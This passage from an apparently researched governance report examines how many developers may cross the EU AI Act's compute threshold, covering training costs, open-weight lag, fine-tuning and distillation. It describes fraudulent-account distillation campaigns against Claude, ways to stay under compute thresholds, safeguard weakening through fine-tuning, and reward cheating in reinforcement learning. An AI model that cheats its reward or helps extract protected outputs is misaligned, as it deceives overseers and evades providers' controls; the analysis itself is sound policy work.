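The count for that half-year is therefore between four and nine models, and the forecast implies seven or eight. This range is consistent with the forecast but too wide to confirm it, and companies have published too little since then to extend the check to 2026. All nine possible models came from xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Huawei's Pangu Ultra, at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, exceeded the EU's fixed threshold but would have been far below a relative one.

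Epoch's own forecast is for fewer models near the frontier. In its median scenario, 11 models a year use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest training run by 2030. That number grows by 11% a year, which implies six or seven models in 2025. The two forecasts differ by about a factor of two, but in both, a relative threshold would keep the number of new models manageable.

### Why models can multiply faster than providers

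The number of models equals the number of providers multiplied by the average number of models each has released. In mid-2025, 12 developers had released an average of 2.75 models each, for a total of 33. If the total grows fivefold to 165 and the same 12 developers make all the models, the average rises to just under 14.

The pace this requires is not unusual. Going from 33 to 165 requires 132 new models in three and a half years, or about 38 a year. OpenAI had 8 models on Epoch's list in the 27 months after it released GPT-4 in March 2023, or about 3.6 a year, so eleven companies working at that pace would be enough to reach 165. The running total also never falls, because it still includes models that their developers have withdrawn.

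The result changes quickly if newcomers make some of the models. The table assumes that all 12 original developers remain and 132 new models appear:

| Share of new models from newcomers | Models per newcomer | Newcomers | Developers in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 12 |
| A quarter | 3 | 11 | 23 |
| Half | 2 | 33 | 45 |
| All | 1 | 132 | 144 |

The first row is closest to the chairs' assumption, but even the second would mean more than 15 developers. Some of them would not sell in the EU, so there would be fewer legal providers than developers. The chairs' range could therefore still hold with a modest number of newcomers, but probably not with as many as in the third row.

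The most likely way for the pattern to end is for training at 10^25 FLOP to become cheap enough for companies far from the frontier. In 2025 it cost tens of millions of dollars. The number of providers could also jump without more large training runs if the Commission designated many smaller models because of their reach, or if the law treated more of the companies that modify models as providers.

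The tier above 10^23 FLOP gives some idea of how the number of models above a fixed threshold can grow. OpenAI's GPT-3 passed that level in 2020, when hardly anyone else could, and five years later Epoch knew of at least 201 such models. By September 2025, developers in the EU had made 45 of the large-scale models in Epoch's database, and British developers had made 41. Above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch lists two models from the EU, both from Mistral, and none from Britain. If the higher tier grows in the same way, the new models may come from companies that are not on today's list by March 2028, five years after GPT-4.

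## Why training frontier models may stay in few hands

A newcomer can aim for the frontier or for the fixed level of 10^25 FLOP. A frontier model costs more to train every year, while any fixed amount of training computation gets cheaper. The economic case for concentration applies to the frontier and is a poor basis for predicting how many companies will be able to cross the EU's threshold.

### High fixed costs, low running costs

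*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), a study of competition among AI developers, divides a developer's costs into three kinds. Pre-training is a large fixed cost, adapting the model to a particular use is a smaller one, and running it for each customer is cheap. A company that spends $500 million on a model must recover $500 from each of a million customers, but only $5 from each of 100 million. The company with more customers can charge less or keep more money for the next model. It also saves because it can use one model to edit text, plan holidays and find errors in code, instead of paying for a separate training run for each market.

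An industry is a natural monopoly if one company can supply the whole market more cheaply than several could. Korinek and Vipra see growing pressure toward natural monopoly in frontier AI. Suppose customers pay developers, in total, $60 billion a year more than it costs to run the models, and each developer must spend $10 billion a year to stay at the frontier. The market can then support six developers. If the cost of staying at the frontier rises to $30 billion and the market does not grow, it can support only two. The market is in fact growing, and Korinek and Vipra leave open whether it will grow faster than the required investment.

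In November 2024 the market for frontier models looked fiercely competitive. Sixteen developers had overtaken the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard based on users' votes, and prices barely covered the cost of running the models, leaving nothing to pay for training. Korinek and Vipra compare this to the early years of digital platforms, when many companies competed at a loss until a few survivors took over.

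Customers provide a successful developer with revenue and with usage data that it can use to improve its model. Korinek and Vipra do not think this data is the main source of better models, and if the returns to extra data diminish quickly, this can even help companies that are behind. They worry more about developers using their own best models for research. A company with a better model can write code and run experiments faster, which helps it build the next model sooner.

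Newcomers also have to hire people who already work for the leaders. Researchers like to work where there are plenty of chips, so a company with few chips has to pay them more. Data is a less certain barrier. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a paper sceptical of the big developers' advantages, points out that most training text comes from the public web. But 79% of American news sites in one survey blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software, and Google and Meta can train on material from their own platforms.

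Companies that own large cloud businesses have further advantages. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), they can reserve scarce chips, spread fixed costs over many services and build their models into software that customers already use. Some also own stakes in other developers, as Amazon and Google do in Anthropic. Counting developers can therefore make the market look more competitive than it is.

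### What a frontier model costs

Training costs are growing about 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Training computation is growing faster, at fivefold a year, but better chips offset part of the cost. Since 2023, AI chips' performance per dollar has risen about 49% a year, which implies that costs grow roughly 3.4-fold (5 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 3.4). The improvement was uneven, as performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

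Outsiders can only estimate what the newest models cost. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI programmes, puts the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars for the 2026 generation and $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch's estimates up to July 2026, in which the most expensive training run cost about ten times as much as GPT-4's. These figures may be too low, because developers now disclose so little. They are still well below the $5 billion to $10 billion per run that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in April 2024 for 2025 or 2026.

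The final training run is a small part of the cost of developing a frontier model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about $5 billion worth of computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs for models it released. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) attributed 29–49% of development costs to staff, 47–67% to hardware and 2–6% to energy.

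Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023. This spending covers all its computing, not only training. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front, and a developer that rents one still needs an owner who can raise the money. Anthropic and OpenAI can attract capital on this scale. Ruwitch (2026) reported valuations of $965 billion and $852 billion. Google and Meta can draw on their advertising profits, but very few other companies have either option.

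### The cost of 10^25 FLOP, now and in three years

*Photons = Tokens* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI, gives a cloud price of $2 to $3.50 an hour for each chip. Suppose a developer rents Nvidia H100s at $2.75, the middle of that range, and they run at half their peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, as in the European Commission's sample calculation:

989 × 10^12 × 0.5 × 3,600 ≈ 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP per chip-hour

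10^25 ÷ (1.8 × 10^18) ≈ 5.6 million chip-hours

5.6 million × $2.75 ≈ $15 million

The estimated cost is $11 million at the lowest rental price and $20 million at the highest. If the chips ran at only 30% of peak speed, a realistic risk for an inexperienced team, the cost at the middle price would be about $26 million.

The table compares this run with a frontier run, which is assumed to cost $500 million at the start. In the fast case, recent trends continue for three years, so each year computation per dollar grows by 49% and the cost of a frontier run grows 3.5-fold. The slow case uses rates from the scenario analysis *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026). There, frontier computation grows 2.5-fold a year, but computation per dollar grows by only 25%, because memory now makes up most of the cost of an AI chip and is getting cheaper only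 slowly. The cost of a frontier run therefore doubles each year. In both cases, rental prices follow the cost of chips.

| | Today | In three years, fast case | In three years, slow case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run of 10^25 FLOP | $15 million | $5 million | $8 million |
| Frontier run | $500 million | $21 billion | $4 billion |
| Frontier cost divided by threshold cost | about 30 | about 4,600 | about 500 |

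The fast case is hard to believe for the frontier, because a single $21 billion run would take more than half of what Anthropic now spends on computing in a year, not counting the experiments leading up to it. But even in the slow case, the cost of a frontier run rises eightfold, while the cost of a run at the threshold falls by about half.

Many medium-sized companies could afford $5 million to $8 million for a final training run. The whole project would cost more, because it also includes experiments, data preparation and staff. If total computing cost ten times as much as the final run, as it did at OpenAI in 2024, the computing bill would be about $150 million today and $50 million to $80 million in three years. A company that copies established methods should need fewer experiments, but it will still need some. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on experiments than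 on final runs, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

A company that can afford a training run also needs a reason to do one. In 2029 a company with $8 million could probably download an open-weight model much better than anything it could train for that money. Cheap computation will create many new providers only if companies or governments want their own models for reasons such as secrecy, national control or better performance in a language that existing models handle poorly.

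### The same capability from less computation

Better training methods also reduce costs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. Its central estimate is that developers could match an earlier model with half the computation after 8.4 months, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 months to 14.3. Over three years, the central estimate implies about a 20-fold reduction (2^(36/8.4)), and the confidence interval implies about 6-fold to 250-fold. Combined with the cheaper chips in the two cases above, a 20-fold reduction would lower the cost of matching today's $500 million model to roughly $8 million to $13 million.

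Small developers may gain much less from better algorithms than frontier developers do. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, examined an estimate that better algorithms had made pre-training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They tested the period's main innovations in small training runs and found less than a 10-fold gain, and they estimated from the literature that other innovations added less than another 10-fold. They could account for most of the 22,000-fold gain only by including methods that save proportionally more computing power as training runs get larger.

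Some developers have nevertheless matched recent frontier models with far less computation. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Grok 4, from July 2025, scores 147 and took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Kimi K2.5, which the Beijing company Moonshot released in January 2026, scores 148 and took about 5.8 × 10^24, almost 90 times less. This pair exaggerates the general trend. Epoch thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, and Anthropic has accused Moonshot of training on Claude's outputs. But Kimi K2.5 is below the EU threshold, and so are DeepSeek-V3.2 and Zhipu's GLM-4.7, both from December 2025. So while cheaper chips can add to the number of providers with systemic-risk duties, better algorithms can add capable developers who don't have those duties.

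### How far open-weight models lag behind

A frontier developer has to recover much of a model's cost before others offer something as good for less, and it may not have long to do so. Using Epoch's index, Edwards and Emberson (2026) found in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. Epoch's figure in October 2025 was three months.

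Tests that developers cannot prepare for tend to show a longer lag behind the frontier. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, using benchmarks it had committed to in advance, some of which were not public. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, the model looked only about two months behind. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, reports a similar difference, with a lag of 8–10 months on private benchmarks and 4–6 months on public ones.

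Skill at cyberattacks matters more to a safety regulator than a general score. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports tests of models on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks, including a 32-step attack on a corporate network. On the short tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On the simulated network, it matched those released just under seven months earlier. In 2025 the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months. By October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, so the gap may have stopped narrowing.

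Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, are more confident that the gap is closing. They divide the history of language models into three eras and find that open models caught up in half the time in each new era. In the latest era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. But they measured the time it took to match the first leading models of each era, and the leaders had released better models by then. Open models can reach a fixed target sooner without getting closer to the frontier.

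Moonshot's Kimi K3 seemed to bring Chinese developers much closer to American ones in July 2026. It beat the leading American models in a test of front-end coding, and Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) described the US lead as almost gone. The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, then tested the model together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that it was significantly worse at cyber tasks than the newest frontier models.

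*The End of the Foundation Model Era* concludes that cheap rivals only a few months behind could make frontier training a bad business. Its main example is DeepSeek-R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 at a reported training cost of under $6 million. That figure is plausible for the final run alone, since the 4 × 10^24 FLOP that Epoch estimates for R1 would cost about $6 million at the rental price used above. It would not cover DeepSeek's research, staff or failed experiments.

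So far, customers have kept paying for the most capable models. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* describes a scenario in which the frontier becomes something like the market for luxury cars, with a minority of demanding customers paying for the best models and everyone else using cheaper ones. Such a market might support even fewer frontier developers than there are now.

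### Competing with a tenth of the computing power

Chinese developers have stayed this close with far fewer chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI. To make up for such a gap, a smaller developer needs an advantage its richer rivals cannot also use. A new method that makes everybody's training twice as efficient does not narrow a tenfold gap in computing power.

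Epoch doubts that smaller companies will discover better methods first, because testing ideas takes a lot of computation and the richest developers can pay researchers more. Early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic are about twice those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Copying works better for smaller companies, and several built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. But the leaders can copy too, especially from open models, and they move ahead while a follower spends perhaps three months on its own training run. Training on a stronger model's outputs may let a company catch up with a rival that uses several times as much computation, though Epoch doubts it can close a tenfold gap. Epoch admits that the evidence for all this is limited.

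China's chip shortage may worsen before it eases, because of American export controls and the slower progress of Chinese chipmakers. Huawei's large data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad could make up some of the difference.

### Who has entered and who has left

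xAI is the best evidence that a newcomer can buy a place at the frontier. Its Grok-2 was among the top three on the users' leaderboard within 17 months of the company's founding in March 2023. Korinek and Vipra take this as proof that the market is open to anyone willing to spend enough. Elon Musk could raise the money and already owned a social network full of training data, so his example may not help many others.

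Other new developers are well funded. DeepSeek has raised billions of dollars, and Thinking Machines, an American start-up, released an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters in July 2026, as Tunguz (2026) reported. Crossing the EU threshold is easier than reaching the frontier. Alibaba may have crossed the threshold with Qwen3-Max in September 2025. Epoch's speculative estimate of that model's training compute is 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which would make Alibaba a thirteenth developer above the threshold.

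Governments could also fund frontier models, but they would have to pay more for each generation. *Sovereign by necessity?* points out that a state can soon obtain a fixed level of capability cheaply, but by then its adversaries may have better systems. Aramco, which the Saudi state controls, was already among the twelve developers above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025, though its model was far from the frontier. Other state-backed projects are likely to add more providers near the threshold than at the frontier.

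Three start-ups stopped competing at the frontier in 2024, which fits the argument about rising fixed costs. Microsoft paid Inflection $650 million for a licence when it took over the start-up's team. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the growing expense of competing at the frontier played an important part in all three deals. Each start-up's people and technology went to a company that already owned one of the world's largest cloud businesses.

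## What fine-tuning and distillation let smaller companies do

A company that cannot pay for a frontier training run can start from an existing model. It can train that model further (fine-tuning) or train its own model on the existing model's answers (distillation). University groups and start-ups can afford both, and neither usually adds much to the computation that counts under the AI Act. Whether this produces new frontier developers depends on how much of a strong model's ability a newcomer can reproduce, and on whether it can keep doing so as the best models improve.

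### Four ways to build on a trained model

Full fine-tuning continues the original training on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. The developer gives the model an example, compares its output with the desired one, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the difference. This requires access to the parameters, so the model must be open-weight or its owner must sell fine-tuning as a service. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. The model usually gets better at a particular job, such as maths or following instructions, while its general ability stays much the same.

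Low-rank adaptation is a cheaper version, in which the developer freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of new ones alongside them. A language model stores most of its parameters in large grids of numbers, or matrices. If one of these, W, has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it holds about 67 million parameters. The developer adds the product of two thin matrices, B with 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and A with 16 rows and 8,192 columns:

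W' = W + B × A

B and A together hold about 262,000 parameters, or 0.4% of the number in W, and only these change during training.

Low-rank adaptation mainly saves memory. Full fine-tuning commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a model with 72 billion parameters fills about fifteen H100 chips. With low-rank adaptation, two or three chips may be enough. The method saves less computation, because every example still has to pass through the whole model. The Commission's formula counts six operations per parameter per token. About two of those are used to calculate the change to each original parameter, and the developer can skip only those two. The method is better suited to changing a model's style, format or specialism than to teaching it a large body of new knowledge.

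In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks whose results a program can check, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests. The training makes the choices in the model's better attempts more likely. This can change how the model plans, uses tools and corrects its mistakes over a long task. The developer needs the model's parameters or a hosted training service, as well as thousands of good tasks and a scoring method that the model cannot easily cheat. A short run may take a small fraction of the computation used in the original training, but a long run can take more than the original training did.

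In distillation, a developer uses either kind of fine-tuning to train a "student" model on material produced by a stronger "teacher" model. The simplest version requires only customer access to the teacher, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' outputs to build competing models. In on-policy distillation, the student generates an attempt and the teacher scores each step, so the developer usually needs the teacher's parameters.

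Training a model on another model's answers can cost very little. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. If the examples averaged 4,000 tokens, one pass over them would take about 1.9 × 10^19 FLOP. One chip could do that in ten hours, for about $30 at the rental price used earlier. Alibaba used roughly 400,000 times as much computation to train the original model.

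Altering a model in any of these ways can weaken its safeguards.

### Gaps in the compute threshold

Pistillo and Villalobos worry that developers could stay below a compute threshold while gaining the capabilities of models above it. Besides fine-tuning and distillation, they discuss heavy use of inference compute and "model expansion", in which a developer builds a small trained model into a larger one and trains the added parts. They propose a remedy for each:

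| Technique | Estimated effect | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | New general ability from about 15% extra computation | Count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training computation |
| Distillation and similar reuse | Up to about 10 times less training computation | Apply the duties if the teacher is above the threshold, or lower the threshold tenfold for the student |
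| Model expansion | 20–76% less training computation | Lower the EU threshold to 5 × 10^24 FLOP for such models, or to 2 × 10^24 to be cautious |
| Extra inference compute | About 100 times less training computation for 100 to 1,000 times more computation per request | Convert the extra into equivalent training computation and add it to the total |

They derive the 15% from a scaling law, a formula fitted to earlier models that predicts how a model's errors fall as its developer uses more computation. In this one, error is proportional to computation raised to the power of −0.15. Measured error varies by about 1% by chance, so they treat a fall of 2% as the smallest that is clearly real:

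0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

A developer therefore needs 14.4% more computation, or about 15%. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, that 15% would cost about $2.3 million at the earlier rental price, so few hobbyists or small research groups would reach it.

The 15% threshold is for detectable improvement in general prediction, and a company can gain a particular skill with much less computation. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a technique that greatly improved a language model's results on some tasks with only 0.1% to 1% of the pre-training computation. They proposed the 15% rule for an American reporting order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The EU already counts a developer's own fine-tuning toward a model's total computation. For a company that modifies somebody else's model, the Commission set the threshold at one third of the original computation, more than twice as high as the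 15% rule.

The evidence for a tenfold saving from distillation is weaker, and some of it concerns model size rather than training computation. In one experiment with game-playing agents, student agents needed 9.58 times fewer training steps to match an agent trained from scratch. In another experiment, the best distilled language models saved only 60% of the computation. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that these experiments were not designed to measure such savings.

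Their proposal to regulate every student of a large teacher would also apply very widely. The Shanghai team might have had to meet the duties of a systemic-risk provider after spending $30 on training. A tenfold lower threshold, 10^24 FLOP, would be easier to apply, and fewer than 40 organisations had trained a model above that level when they wrote. The Commission adopted neither idea in its guidelines, which don't count the compute used to train the teacher towards the student's total. A company could therefore train a very large model, never release it and sell only a distilled version that falls below the threshold.

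Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) object more broadly in *Data-Centric AI Governance* that a small model with the right data can match a large one in a narrow and possibly dangerous field. They cite a model with 170 million parameters that beat a Google model with 3 billion at marking out objects in images, scoring 81.7 to 73.4. But a model that can only mark out objects is not general-purpose, so the systemic-risk rules would not cover it. A general-purpose model that a company has made unusually good at one valuable task is a harder case for the Act.

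### What Cursor built on a Chinese model

Cursor, a San Francisco company that sells software for writing code with AI, has made such a model. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's open-weight model, which has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. Cursor first continued the pre-training on a large dataset, mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks, in the same software environment that its customers use, and updated all the parameters.

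Composer 2 scored 61.7 on Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, and 73.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of bug fixing. Cursor considers these scores comparable to those of the best systems of the time. The model also scored 61.3 on Cursor's own benchmark, which uses tasks from its engineers' daily work. The median task there involves changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in the public tests. But Cursor ran all these tests itself, and it had trained the model for the kind of work in its own benchmark.

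For the next version, Composer 2.5 (May 2026), Cursor kept the same base model and trained it on 25 times as many synthetic tasks, according to the company's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. In one kind of task, an AI agent removes a feature from a working program, the model has to rebuild it, and the program's existing tests check the result. Composer 2.5 came third on an independent index of coding agents by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Cursor could therefore compete with the leading developers in one commercially important field without having pre-trained the base model.

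It was probably not cheap. The newsletter *Model Drop* (2026) attributes 85% of Composer 2.5's total computation to Cursor's own training, though this may be an outside estimate. Epoch's figure for Kimi K2.5 is 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If that was the other 15%, Cursor added about 3.3 × 10^25:

5.8 × 10^24 × (0.85 ÷ 0.15) ≈ 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP

This would be more than five times what Moonshot used and more than three times the EU threshold, and would cost about $50 million at the earlier rental price. It would also far exceed the one-third mark at which a modifier normally becomes a provider. If the 85% is even roughly right, the best-known product company to catch up through further training is also a new developer training on the scale the Act was written to cover.

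Moonshot said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through a training platform run by Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership. So Cursor did not need its own copy of the model on its own chips.

### New ability or better use of old ability

Many researchers think that fine-tuning mostly brings out what a model can already do. Pistillo and Villalobos cite two studies of models' internal workings that found fine-tuning tends to strengthen or lightly adapt existing mechanisms. Other researchers have similarly argued that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to choose good solutions it could already find, but doesn't enable it to find new ones. If so, a small company can never get far beyond the abilities of the base model that the original developer has given away.

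One way to test this is to let a model try each problem several times and count the problems it solves at least once. If training only helps the model choose among solutions it could already produce, its average success rate should rise while this "best-of-K" score stays flat. Both scores rose throughout Cursor's training. Cursor concludes that the model was reaching correct solutions that repeated attempts had not found before.

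This is good evidence for coding, but it comes from one company's tests, and the earlier model might have solved some of the problems it missed in K attempts if it had been given many more. Cursor also had far more training data and computation than an ordinary fine-tuning project. In another experiment, it continued pre-training a smaller Qwen model with three different amounts of computation, then applied the same reinforcement learning to each version. The versions with lower prediction error before reinforcement learning earned higher rewards after it. This fits the explanation that researchers disagree because a few thousand examples mostly bring out existing skills, while training on Cursor's scale can add new ones. Because training on that scale is more expensive, it will create fewer new developers.

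The distinction matters less to the person using the model. If a base model has a dangerous skill that it rarely shows, cheap training that makes the skill reliable increases the risk. The original provider would have to find that skill before release, because the company that fine-tunes the model may never test for it.

### What a student learns from its teacher

Distilled models often improve at tasks their training did not cover, but unevenly. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports an experiment with Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model. Training on worked solutions from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash raised its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from under 1% to between 52% and 55%. Training on questions and final answers alone raised it only to 3%. On a harder set of maths problems, worked solutions raised the score from 1% to between 12% and 16%, while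 questions and final answers alone raised it to 11%. The near-zero starting scores suggest that part of the gain came from learning how to set out an answer.

Maths training can also help with science. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student model trained only on maths with the standard method improved from 38.9 to 54.4 on GPQA-Diamond, a test of advanced science questions. Its teacher, a smaller specialist model, scored 51.8. The student's score for following instructions fell from 26.3 to 25.9, but a modified method avoided that loss.

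The results of distillation depend heavily on the choice of teacher. In *ActionOPD* (2026), small models trained to act as agents gained 3.3 to 6.9 points on average across four benchmarks excluded from their training, and the stronger teacher produced the stronger students. But when the teacher in *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) had specialised too heavily in one task, its student did very well on that task and much worse on others. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) reports on a student from a different model family than its teacher. The student's gains in maths carried over to another language and to longer problems, but did not always transfer as strongly to other subjects.

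The student models in these experiments were small, mostly with 3 to 8 billion parameters. A student can beat its teacher on particular tests, but no experiment showed a small model matching a frontier model overall. Kimi K3's uneven results in coding and cyber tasks suggest that the larger Chinese models, too, can do well on particular tests without matching frontier models overall.

### The dispute between American and Chinese developers

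Anthropic made the most detailed complaints about distillation in 2026. In February, its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them and DeepSeek for about 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

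*Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported on a letter to US senators about nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July, and over 23 million to Moonshot. It named seven Chinese companies in all, adding Zhipu, Xiaomi and SenseTime.

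The same month, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, went further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They described distillation as the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", and said DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million was misleading because it left out the cost of the data DeepSeek took from American models.

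China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, reported for the state-run Global Times that the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including in the United States, and threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese companies for it. The ministry had said in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. According to AsiaOne, Chinese officials privately told American officials that month that they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but promised nothing specific.

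Both sides accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, and Anthropic says frontier developers routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. The two sides disagree about whether Chinese companies took the outputs without permission and how much those outputs helped. Anthropic's detailed account of customer traffic is fairly strong evidence that outputs were collected on a large scale, even though Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports export controls against China.

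There is less evidence for the agencies' stronger claim, that distillation is the core of Chinese development. They list GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the teacher models for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, but the original R1 came out in January 2025, months before any of the three, so they can only have contributed to later versions. The agencies also write that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but the only attempt to distill Fable that Anthropic describes was by Zhipu, which gave up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

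The number of exchanges is an imperfect measure of how much a student model learned, because some of the Chinese companies also used Claude to grade answers or write software, and not every exchange became a training example. Still, Anthropic says that its own experiments produced large gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also found that a distilled model could help someone gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges contained little about either subject. It gives no figures, but the experiment in which maths training improved science scores makes some transfer between subjects plausible.

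Even the largest distillation campaign would add little to the training compute counted for a student model under EU rules. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, and the teacher used 200 billion parameters for each token, generating them would take about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, at roughly two operations per parameter per token. That is just over 1% of the EU threshold. If the true figure were ten times higher, it would still be about an eighth of the threshold.

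All seven companies that Anthropic accused already trained their own large models. Distillation seems to have helped existing developers stay close to the frontier, rather than letting a company with a few million dollars join them.

### Losing access to the teacher or the weights

A company that trains its model on the outputs of a rival's model depends on access that the rival can try to cut off. Anthropic now shows users summaries of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, blocks suspected distillation campaigns and can ask customers it finds suspicious to prove their identity. The summaries should help only partly. In tests reported in *The Distillation Game*, student models learned less from summaries than from full reasoning but still made substantial gains.

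Zhipu missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5 partly because of these safeguards against distillation, according to anonymous sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). New American restrictions on renting chips abroad could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it lost all its overseas computing power, which suggests that access to chips matters at least as much as access to a model to distil from.

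Zhipu still released GLM-5.4 on 23 November. It built the model on an existing one with 750 billion parameters and said that a new design let GLM-5.4 match models three or four times larger. A delay of a few months is also a modest loss for a company that was already some months behind the frontier. It would be more serious for a small developer without a large base model of its own to build on.

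Open weights are harder to take away. A company that has downloaded a model can keep using its copy even if the developer keeps the next version private, but that copy will fall further behind each year. Nearly 200 American start-ups have urged the US government not to cut off access to Chinese open models, according to Chen and Li. Zhou (2026) reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, as of October, the government had not put the accused companies on its export blacklist.

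Cursor is already reducing its dependence on other companies' weights. It is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total computation used for Composer 2.5. If the 85% estimate is right, that would be close to 4 × 10^26 FLOP, not far below the figure for Grok 4, which had the largest training run with a public estimate. Cursor can attempt this because SpaceXAI has a data centre with computing power equivalent to a million H100 chips.

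## What agent software adds to a model

Cursor improved a model by training it further. A company can also write software around a model without changing the model itself, which costs far less and adds nothing to the training computation that the AI Act counts. Developers call this software scaffolding or a harness, and a plainer name is an agent wraparound. Almost any software company can write one. Whether this gives more companies frontier capability depends on how much a wraparound adds to the model.

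### The parts of a wraparound

*MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of medical agents, defines a harness as three procedures that run in a loop. C assembles what the model will read, U carries out the action the model chooses, and T decides when to stop:

context = C(state)

action = model(context)

(result, new state) = U(state, action)

repeat until T(state) = 1

The state includes the history so far, the files, the plan and the remaining budget. The model supplies only the action.

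*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs. Codex first sends the model a prompt with general instructions, a list of available tools, a description of what it may do on the computer, and the user's request. The model outputs either a message for the user or a tool call, such as a command to run. If it outputs a tool call, Codex runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call.

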